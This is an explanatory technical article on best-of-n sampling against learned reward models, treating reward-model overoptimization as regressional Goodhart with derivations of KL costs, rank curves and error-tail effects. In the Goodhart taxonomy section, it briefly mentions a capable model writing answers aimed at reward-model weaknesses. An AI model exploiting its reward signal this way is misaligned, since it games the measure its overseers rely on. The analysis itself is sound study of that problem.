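# Best-of-n sampling against learned reward models as a case of regressional Goodhart

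## What best-of-n sampling is and why it tests selection on a noisy score

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without changing the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question n times yields n different answers. A second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score meant to reflect its quality, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Engineers also call this rejection sampling or reranking. The language model that supplies the answers is called the reference policy, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is whatever produces the behaviour.

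The reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute. Best-of-n is an unusually convenient setting for studying how much each contributes and how the balance changes as n grows from 4 to 400. The same question arises with any selection on a noisy score.

### How a reward model learns to score

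Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit one to human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard statistical account of such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all comparisons,

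loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the judge preferred and y₂ the other one. The function σ turns a score difference into a probability: no difference means 50%, one point means 73%, two points 88%. If the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it puts that answer two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way.

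The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 1.9 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer, which predicts words, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number.

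The human judgments used to train reward models are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on a subset of its summary comparisons, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to a finite number of such judgments will score some answers wrongly, however large the model is.

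### One prompt, four candidates

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and n is 4. The numbers below are invented. The proxy reward S is the reward model's score, which determines the winner. The true reward R is the quality we want, on the same scale, and the error is S − R.

| Answer | Proxy reward S | True reward R | Error S − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but thin | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
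| B: fluent, with one mistake | 1.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| C: correct and clear, plainly worded | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| D: credits the reflection of the sea | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns B, although C was the best answer. B's true reward is 1.2, which is still above the average of 0.7 for the four answers. The reward model scored B at 1.9, overestimating it even though the errors across all four answers add up to zero. The proxy–true gap is the winner's expected proxy reward minus its expected true reward.

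### From summaries to inference-time selection

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to summarize Reddit posts. It was a simple alternative to the usual method, reinforcement learning, which trains the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. They drew N summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written ones and kept the summary that the reward model scored highest. They added some of the selected summaries to the comparison data for later reward models. They also used best-of-n to study the effects of selection, by having people judge the results up to best-of-2048. At equal average scores, judges found the summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning similar in quality.

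Best-of-n sampling outperformed reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. A reward model selected the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Combining the two methods added little. Part of the advantage of best-of-64 may come from visiting many more websites over 64 attempts than in one, rather than from the scoring.

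Best-of-n sampling takes extra computation when answering, because the model generates n answers for every one delivered. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of selection was the most efficient use of a given compute budget. The method is now part of a larger family of inference-time algorithms, which Liu and colleagues list among the recent extensions of learning from human feedback. It requires a language model and a scorer, but not the ability to train either.

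### What stands in for true reward

The table above simply stipulated R. Experimenters have to get it from somewhere, and they have three stand-ins.

One way to measure the true quality of an answer is with a gold reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This makes true quality easy to measure at any n, but the gold model only stands in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and gold models share mistakes, the experiment cannot detect them.

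Human judgments are closer to what one wants to measure, but they are slow and expensive to collect and, as the agreement rates show, inconsistent. To rely on them less, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of the comparisons and used it to predict human preference. It predicted well up to n = 64, but they expected it to overestimate human preference at sufficiently large n.

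Some tasks have an answer checker, a program that compares the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs code against tests. A checker takes few resources to run and doesn't rely on subjective judgment. However, it works only where a right answer exists, it usually returns only pass or fail, and it passes a faulty derivation that reaches the right number.

None of these is a definitive measure of quality. Labelers sometimes choose responses that only appear to match their intent, and a gold reward model can't measure that mismatch.

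### Goodhart's law and its four types

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people now quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that go under this name:

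- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, the difference between proxy and goal. A reward model fitted to inconsistent judgments overrates some answers by accident, and the top scorer is likelier than most to be one of them.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length far beyond the range where length helps.
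- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer can raise its score and add no information.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. A sufficiently capable language model could write answers aimed at known weaknesses of the reward model.

Best-of-n mostly involves the regressional and extremal types. Garrabrant introduced the four types in an earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which says that the causal type disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. Best-of-n only samples, so by this test it avoids the causal type. Gao and colleagues define the causal type differently. They would count a preference for long answers as causal even under selection, though they expect it to look much like the regressional type in their measurements.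 They thought the models in their experiments were too weak for the adversarial type, and cautioned that their results might not extend to stronger models.

Regressional Goodhart has an exact meaning when S = R + error, where S is the score, R is the true reward, and the error is independent of R and averages zero over the reference policy's answers. With n = 1 there is no selection, so the expected gap between S and R is zero. With n above 1, an answer wins by having a high R, a high error or some of both, so the winner's expected error is positive. That expected error is the shortfall, the average amount by which the winner's true reward falls below its score because selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise.

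This is the mildest of the four types. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize) are familiar cases. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that, when nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest proxy value is still the one to choose, but one should expect its true value to be lower than its proxy value. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this. When true reward is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or confined to a narrow range, expected true reward rises steadily with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional type the easiest to beat because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount it.

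*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, because Goodhart wrote of a regularity that collapses, whereas in the pure regressional case the relation between S and R is the same among the top scorers as everywhere else. The results disappoint people only because they read S as if it were R. Experiments in which true reward falls as n grows therefore need a further explanation, either less well-behaved noise or another mechanism.

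### Why best-of-n is a clean test

Reinforcement learning changes the language model during training, so a disappointing true reward has several possible causes, including the reward model, the training settings, and a loss of variety in the model's answers. Best-of-n sampling trains nothing during selection. The reference policy produces the same distribution of candidates at n = 4 as at n = 4,000, and only the selected answer's position in that distribution changes.

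A single parameter, n, sets the selection pressure. Only the order of the scores determines which answer is selected, so, as Stiennon and colleagues note, rescaling the reward model's scores without changing their order makes no difference. The value of n also determines, by a formula, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the reference policy. The language model writes each candidate without seeing the others or their scores, so the candidates are independent draws and the ordinary statistics of the largest of n random values apply.

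Nakano and colleagues draw one pool of N answers per question and work out which answer would win in every possible subset of size n. This takes fewer samples than repeatedly drawing 64 answers to measure best-of-64 and then starting again for best-of-32, so it makes fine-grained curves practical. If the pool is sorted by proxy reward from worst to best, the answer in place i wins in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over the pool, with each answer weighted by the fraction of subsets it wins, gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n result for every n up to N.

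The four answers about the sky are enough to show this. They form six pairs, of which B wins three, C two and A one. The averages are as follows.

| n | Winner's mean proxy reward | Winner's mean true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward starts at zero and grows, even though the errors in the pool average zero. The true reward drops slightly at the end only because this example has just four answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is not the best. A real experiment averages over many prompts and much larger pools.

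Best-of-n sampling is suitable only for a small amount of optimization, according to an OpenAI post on its mathematics, because each further step away from the reference policy multiplies the number of answers one has to draw. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000.

### What the label "regressional" assumes

Calling the shortfall regressional assumes that the reward model's error is unrelated to true reward, so knowing how good an answer is would not help you predict whether the reward model overrates it. This can hold even though a trained reward model gives a particular answer the same score every time, because the randomness comes from which answers the language model produces. Even a fixed bonus for long answers can act as noise if length is unrelated to quality.

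There is reason to doubt that errors are so well behaved. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary longer, their larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, about as often as human judges did. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 76% for the judges. The same model scored a post's title repeated twice above the plain title in about 42% of cases. Their smaller model usually scored summaries of embarrassing stories higher with "What should I do?" added to the end, even though the stories' writers were not asking for advice.

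In those last two probes, the change makes the summary worse but the score often goes up anyway, so the error rises as true reward falls. Whether this matters for best-of-n depends on how often the reference policy writes such summaries and whether they are concentrated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence. Independence is hard to check because it can hold well enough among ordinary answers but fail in the top thousandth of scores, where best-of-1,000 selects most of its answers.

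## How strongly best-of-n selects: the winner's rank and the KL cost

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. If we assume that no two answers tie, we can therefore calculate from n alone how high the winner will rank and how much the selected answers will differ from ordinary ones, whatever the reward model.

### The rank of the winner

An answer's rank u is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score below it. An answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the rank of a single random answer from the policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

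The best of n answers has rank u or lower only if all n of them do. Each has probability u of ranking that low and the draws are independent, so the probability for the whole set is uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the winner's rank:

density at u = n·u^(n−1).

With n = 1 the density is 1 everywhere, because there is no selection. With n = 4 it is 4u³, which makes answers at the top of the ranking four times as common as before and answers in the middle half as common. No answer can become more than n times as likely, because best-of-n can return only what it has drawn. If the language model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular bad answer, best-of-64 has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of returning it, however highly the reward model scores it.

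The winner's average rank is n/(n+1). This is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the reference policy, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n chooses from n of them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this win rate is at most n/(n+1), since ties only lower it. For n = 64 without ties, it is 98.5%. The win rate is computed with the same reward model that selected the winner, so it does not measure quality.

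### From rank to KL divergence

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers. If p is the probability of an answer after selection and q is its probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the selected answers. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

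The simplest case is a rule that keeps the top fraction w of answers. Every surviving answer becomes 1/w times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/w), and keeping the top 1% gives 4.6 nats. OpenAI's post on best-of-n uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization one has done.

For best-of-n, selection changes how often each rank appears but not which answers appear at a given rank. The ratio p/q for an answer is therefore the ratio for its rank, which is n·u^(n−1) divided by 1. Averaging its logarithm over the winner's ranks gives

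KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du.

The logarithm splits into log n and (n−1)·log u. The density integrates to 1, so the first part contributes log n:

KL = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du.

Integration by parts turns the remaining integral into the boundary term uⁿ·log u, which vanishes at both ends, minus the integral of u^(n−1), which is 1/n. The integral is therefore −1/n, and

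KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is almost one nat less than log n, the value for always sampling from the top 1/n of answers. It is lower because best-of-n selects less strictly. For large n, about 37% of winners come from below the top 1/n.

| n | Winner's average rank | Half of winners rank above | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 84.1% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 95.8% | 1.84 |
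| 64 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.93% | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 99.999% | 10.00 |

Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so going from 5.9 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many answers.

A related rule keeps drawing answers until one scores above a fixed threshold. If a fraction w of answers clear the threshold, the rule needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) nats and wins 1 − w/2 of the time. Beirami and colleagues compare the two rules. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n has a slightly higher win rate but needs more draws. For example, to match the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, the threshold has to admit the top 4.2% of answers. The threshold rule then needs 24 draws on average and wins 97.9% of the time, against 98.5% for best-of-64. Using it this way requires knowing where to set the threshold for each prompt.

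### When the formula is only an upper bound

The KL formula assumes a continuum of possible answers, so it overestimates the divergence when a language model has only a few likely answers. For example, a model asked for the capital of France produces the same few sentences again and again, so drawing 64 samples is hardly different from drawing 20.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence in a footnote, without conditions, and later papers adopted it. OpenAI's post added the condition that there be no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Strictly speaking, language models violate this condition, because every answer they write has positive probability. Beirami and colleagues, who say they disprove the formula, more exactly show that without the condition it is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, which is sometimes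 far lower.

In the smallest example, a model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the second answer's probability rises from 1/2 towards 1. It can at most double, so the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2.

| n | True KL | Formula |
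|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |

After about ten draws, further sampling changes nothing, but the formula keeps rising without limit. In general, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε), where ε is the reference policy's probability of generating the top-scoring answer.

The KL divergence can rise again after levelling off. Beirami and colleagues also construct a model with five answers, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. As n increases, best-of-n first settles on the best of the four common answers, with a KL divergence of about log 4, or 1.4 nats. The divergence stays there until n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear, then climbs towards 9.2 nats. The formula rises smoothly throughout and matches the true curve almost nowhere.

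Ties between different answers have a similar effect. Suppose the scorer is a checker that half the answers pass, and ties are broken at random. Once one answer passes, drawing more makes no difference, so the KL divergence again levels off at log 2, even if there are millions of distinct passing answers. Beirami and colleagues assume that every answer has its own score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the upper bound still holds when answers share scores. The proof uses the fact that passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart.

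The formula's error depends mostly on how often the model repeats an answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats at n = 64, but the bound allows an error of 2 nats at n = 1,000 and so guarantees little. They also prove that once n is much larger than 1/ε, the error is at least roughly log(nε), which grows without limit. For a paragraph-long summary sampled with ordinary randomness, exact repeats should be rare and the formula accurate. For short factual answers, it can fail at small n. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts from the Alpaca dataset and found that when the answers varied little, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They picked the prompts by hand, so the test doesn't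 show how common the problem is.

They also propose an estimator that needs only the reference policy's probability ε for the answer that best-of-n returned:

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log[ (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

The factor (1−ε)ⁿ is the probability that none of the n draws produces this answer. When the answer is rare, that probability is close to 1 and the first term reproduces the old formula. When the answer is common, the second term dominates and gives log(1/ε). The estimator never exceeds the old formula. In the two-answer example with n = 4, the true value is 0.46, the estimator gives 0.50, and the old formula gives 0.64.

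Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimator d(ε) is an upper bound on the KL divergence when ε is taken from the best answer the model could possibly write, but an experimenter sees only the best answer drawn. They conjecture that the average of the estimator over returned answers is also an upper bound. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this, but they have not proved it. The estimate also varies a lot from run to run when a rare, high-scoring answer may or may not turn up.

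Published graphs of reward against KL that use the formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy, so the true trade-off is at least as good as the one plotted.

### A ceiling on the gain in reward

The KL divergence limits how much any change to the answers can raise their average reward. Let r be a reward and μ its average over the reference policy's answers. Mroueh assumes that r is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some σ and every number λ,

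log E[ e^(λ(r−μ)) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where E is the average over the reference policy's answers. Roughly, extreme rewards must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a normally distributed reward the two sides are equal.

The bound then follows from a standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function f, the average of f over the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus log E[e^f]. Putting f = λ(r−μ) and writing "gain" for the rise in average reward gives

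λ · gain ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ leaves gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it becomes

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

The KL formula for best-of-n gives a ceiling of 1.13σ at n = 4, 2.52σ at n = 64, 3.44σ at n = 1,000 and 4.47σ at n = 60,000. For normally distributed scores, the actual gain is close to this ceiling. The highest of 4 scores averages 1.03σ above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24σ above it.

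The bound applies to any method of moving the reference policy by a given KL divergence, including best-of-n. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. Only a reward with heavier tails can. If the tails are sub-gamma, a class between normal and exponential decline, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, and this term eventually outgrows the square-root term. A reward model's last layer outputs an unrestricted number, so we can't rule out heavier tails by assuming that rewards are bounded.

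The ceiling applies to the proxy reward and, with its own σ, to the true reward, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum gain in either. Guaranteeing a minimum gain in true reward requires some assumption about the proxy's error. Mroueh assumes that no answer's proxy reward differs from its true reward by more than ε. The average gain in true reward can then differ from the average gain in proxy reward by at most 2ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small, but ε is the largest error on any answer the model might write, whereas reward-model developers usually report average accuracy.

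### What KL leaves out

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, not whether the answers have improved. If best-of-64 selected the answer with the highest checksum, an arbitrary number computed from data to detect copying errors, the KL divergence would be 3.17 nats, the same as with an excellent reward model, but the answers would be no better on average than without selection. The divergence would also be 3.17 nats if best-of-64 returned the answer the reward model rates worst.

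Real methods also differ in how much they improve answers per nat of KL. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries from reinforcement learning had moved further from the reference policy than best-of-n summaries with the same average score and similar quality. OpenAI warns in its post that "not all nats are equal". Even for two best-of-n runs, equal KL means only that n was the same, apart from the effect of repeats and ties. Whether selection helped depends on how good the answers at each rank are.

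### The rank curve

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. The expected true reward of best-of-n, V(n), is Q averaged over the ranks of the winners:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work. The weights n·u^(n−1) depend only on n, and the reward model affects the result only through the curve Q. Since Q depends only on ranks, two reward models that put the answers in the same order give identical results at every n.

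The identity shows how a small defect at the top ranks can spoil a large search. In the invented example Q(u) = u − ½·u¹⁰⁰, true reward rises with rank to 0.95 at about the 96th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the very top, about the average for a random answer. Integrating gives V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(2(n+100)).

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

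The best n is 15. This reward model orders most pairs of answers correctly and would score fairly well on an accuracy test, but best-of-1,000 does little better than picking an answer at random.

The effect of one more draw has a similar form. The new answer matters only if it beats the current winner. It moves the winner's rank from below u to above u if the first n draws all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability uⁿ(1−u). Weighting each small rise or fall in Q by this probability and summing over all ranks gives V(n+1) − V(n). The weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), the current winner's average rank, so the change from another draw depends mostly on the slope of Q near that rank.

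Gui and colleagues use this to prove that, as n grows, V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q does. They call this the shape-transfer theorem. If true reward never falls as rank rises, increasing n never lowers it on average. If V(n) turns down, Q must turn down somewhere, though best-of-n can smooth away a dip in Q.

The case with a single peak shows why. Suppose Q rises up to some rank u* and falls above it. Dividing the effect of the next draw by u*ⁿ doesn't change its sign, and it gives each rise or fall at rank u the weight (u/u*)ⁿ(1−u). As n grows, this weight shrinks for the rises, where u is less than u*, and grows for the falls, where u is greater than u*. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so at every larger n. So if one more draw has stopped helping, no later draw will help either, and it is safe to stop.

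That stopping rule requires a single peak in the curve being used, normally an average over many prompts. Gui and colleagues warn that this average can have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one, for example when easy prompts peak at a low rank and hard ones at a high rank. The average may then fall and rise again as n grows.

### Estimating the result from one pool

An experiment provides a finite pool of N answers per prompt instead of a known curve. The finite version of the identity is the subset estimator of Nakano and colleagues, which weights each answer's true reward by the share of subsets of size n in which that answer has the highest score. For example, a pool of four answers might have true rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 2, ordered from the lowest score to the highest. The columns for n give each answer's weight.

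| Place by score | True reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected true reward | | 1.5 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2 |

For n = 2, the expected true reward is (1·1 + 2·3 + 3·2)/6 = 13/6. The true rewards rise twice along the ranking and then fall once, and the expected reward does the same as n goes from 1 to 4. Gui and colleagues prove that the shape-transfer theorem holds exactly for such pools, so whenever a reported best-of-n curve turns down, one can also see the true reward fall somewhere along the ranked answers. Tied answers each get the average true reward of their group.

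The estimator is unbiased because every subset of n answers from a random pool is a random sample, and the average of many unbiased estimates is unbiased. It becomes less precise as n approaches the pool size N, because the top-scoring answer always has weight n/N. With a pool of 64, that answer has half the weight in the best-of-32 estimate and all of it in the best-of-64 estimate. When n is close to N, precision therefore has to come from averaging over many prompts.

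There is no estimate beyond the curve's right-hand end, and extending the curve by eye is risky. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models have the same rank curve except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ of the range of true reward. A fault only in the top thousandth of ranks can therefore shift the best-of-16 result by at most 1.6% of that range, which an experiment could easily miss. At n = 1,000, the same fault can shift the result by up to 63% of the range.

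## Independent error: how the winner's score and true reward grow with n

Finding the rank curve of a real reward model takes labelled data. If one assumes how the reward model errs, however, one can calculate the curve, and with it the winner's true reward at every n. The simplest assumption is the additive model behind regressional Goodhart,

S = R + Z,

in which the error Z averages zero and is independent of the true reward R.

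When n is small, the result depends mostly on how large the errors typically are, but as n grows, it comes to depend on how quickly very large errors become rare.

### Normal error: true reward keeps a fixed share of the gain

Suppose R and Z are both normally distributed, and choose the zero point so that R averages zero. To see what a score reveals about true reward, split R into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

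R = k·S + W.

Choose k so that W and S are uncorrelated. The covariance of R and S is Var(R), because the independent error adds nothing to it, so

k = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z)).

For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence. Selecting on S therefore leaves the average of W at zero, and the winner's expected true reward is exactly k times its expected score. The same holds for any other selection rule that uses only the scores.

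The winner's expected score depends on m(n), the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. A standard normal value exceeds a large x with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the largest of n values lies near the level that one value in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) = 1/n gives x = √(2 log n). This is too high at practical sizes (2.88 at n = 64, where m(n) is 2.34), but it gives the right rate of growth. Multiplying m(n) by the standard deviation of S gives

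winner's proxy reward = m(n) · √(Var(R) + Var(Z)),

winner's true reward = m(n) · Var(R) / √(Var(R) + Var(Z)).

If R and Z both have variance 1, the share k is one half.

| n | m(n) | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
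| 60,000 | 4.27 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

At n = 64, the winner's score is 3.31, half from true reward and half from error. As n increases, the true reward and the gap between it and the score both grow without limit, so a widening gap is not a sign of overoptimization.

The noise still lowers the winner's true reward. With a perfect scorer, the best of 64 answers would have a true reward of 2.34 instead of 1.66, and about 13 answers would be enough to reach 1.66. A noisier reward model also gives the winner a higher score. If the variance of the error rises from 1 to 3, the winner's score at n = 64 rises from 3.31 to 4.69, while its true reward falls from 1.66 to 1.17.

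For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so under this model both proxy and true reward grow almost linearly in √KL. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly in √KL, although the curve bent slightly and a straight line extrapolated poorly. This is consistent with normally distributed scores, but we can't infer from it whether the errors are independent of true reward.

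### The regressional Goodhart identity

Gao and colleagues state the relation between score and true reward as an identity. If R and Z are independent, both have densities, and R is normal, then

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R] − E[Z]) · Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(Z)) + remainder,

where the left-hand side is the average true reward of answers with score s. The remainder is zero if Z is also normal. The error may instead have any shape, provided it never strays more than δ from its average, and the remainder then shrinks faster than Var(Z) as δ goes to zero.

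When errors are narrow, an answer with score s must have a true reward close to s, so the proof depends only on how the density of R slopes near s. Above the average the density falls, so answers with a true reward slightly below s and a positive error outnumber those with a true reward slightly above s and a negative error. With R and Z centred on zero, the average true reward at score s is about s·(1 − Var(Z)/Var(R)), which agrees with the formula for small errors.

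The narrow-error version assumes a fixed score and shrinking noise, so it does not apply when the reward model is fixed and n grows. If no error exceeds δ, the gap between score and true reward cannot exceed δ, whereas the shortfall in the formula grows in proportion to the score. With bounded error, the gap eventually levels off, and true reward then rises one point for each point of score.

In both versions, true reward can only rise with the score. For independent error alone to make it fall, the error distribution must have a different shape.

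### Two explanations of an extreme score

Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct, with R = 1, and half are wrong, with R = 0. An answer that scores 6 is either correct with an error of 5 or wrong with an error of 6. Both kinds are equally common, so the odds that the answer is correct are the density of the error at 5 divided by its density at 6.

The table gives these odds for three error distributions, each with scale parameter 1. The Laplace density falls off exponentially, in proportion to e^(−|z|). The Student-t density is bell-shaped, but its tails shrink only as a power of z. The degrees of freedom, ν, set that power, and a smaller ν means heavier tails.

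| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 6 | 245 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,360 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

A correct answer can reach a given score with one unit less error than a wrong one. Under normal error, that unit matters more as the score rises, because an error of 10 is vastly rarer than an error of 9. Under Laplace error, one more unit always makes an error 2.7 times as rare. Under Student-t error, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

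Gui and colleagues prove the general result for true rewards that have a ceiling. Let p be the density of the error and let λ be the limit, for very large errors, of −d/dz log p(z), the rate at which the log of the density falls. As n grows, the winner's expected true reward then approaches one of three values:

- If λ is infinite, as for normal error, true reward approaches its ceiling.
- If λ is finite and positive, as for Laplace error, true reward approaches a plateau between the average and the ceiling. Among the winners, each reward level r appears with its original frequency multiplied by e^(λr), up to a constant.
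- If λ is zero, as for Student-t error, true reward returns to the average of an unselected answer.

If half of the answers are correct, the winner's chance of being correct under Laplace error levels off at 73% (odds of 2.7 to 1). Best-of-n reaches this level quickly because every score above 1 carries the same odds, and with 16 answers there is only about a 0.1% chance that none scores above 1. Drawing more answers after that wastes computation but does no harm.

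With normal error, the winner's true reward does approach the ceiling, but slowly. In the same example with an error of standard deviation σ, Gui and colleagues show that the share of wrong winners shrinks roughly like e^(−√(2 log n)/σ), which is slower than any power of n. The decline is slow because wrong answers become rare only at higher scores, and each equal increase in score requires multiplying n by a larger factor than the last.

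### How heavy tails bring true reward back down

With Student-t error and ν = 3, the winner's chance of being correct peaks at roughly 72% when n is 11. It falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. The reward model in this example has no bias against correct answers at any score. True reward falls because, as n grows, the winner is more often an ordinary answer that received a very large error by chance.

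The location of the peak depends on how large the error must be before its log density starts to fall less steeply. For Student-t error, this happens at √ν units of noise. The peak should therefore come when the winner's score typically reaches √ν units, at an n of about 1 divided by the probability that the error exceeds that level. This rule gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5. Gui and colleagues calculated the exact best values of n for the half-correct example as 5, 11 and 22 to 24. They tried noise scales of 1 and 3 and found that the scale mostly changes the height of the peak, not its position.

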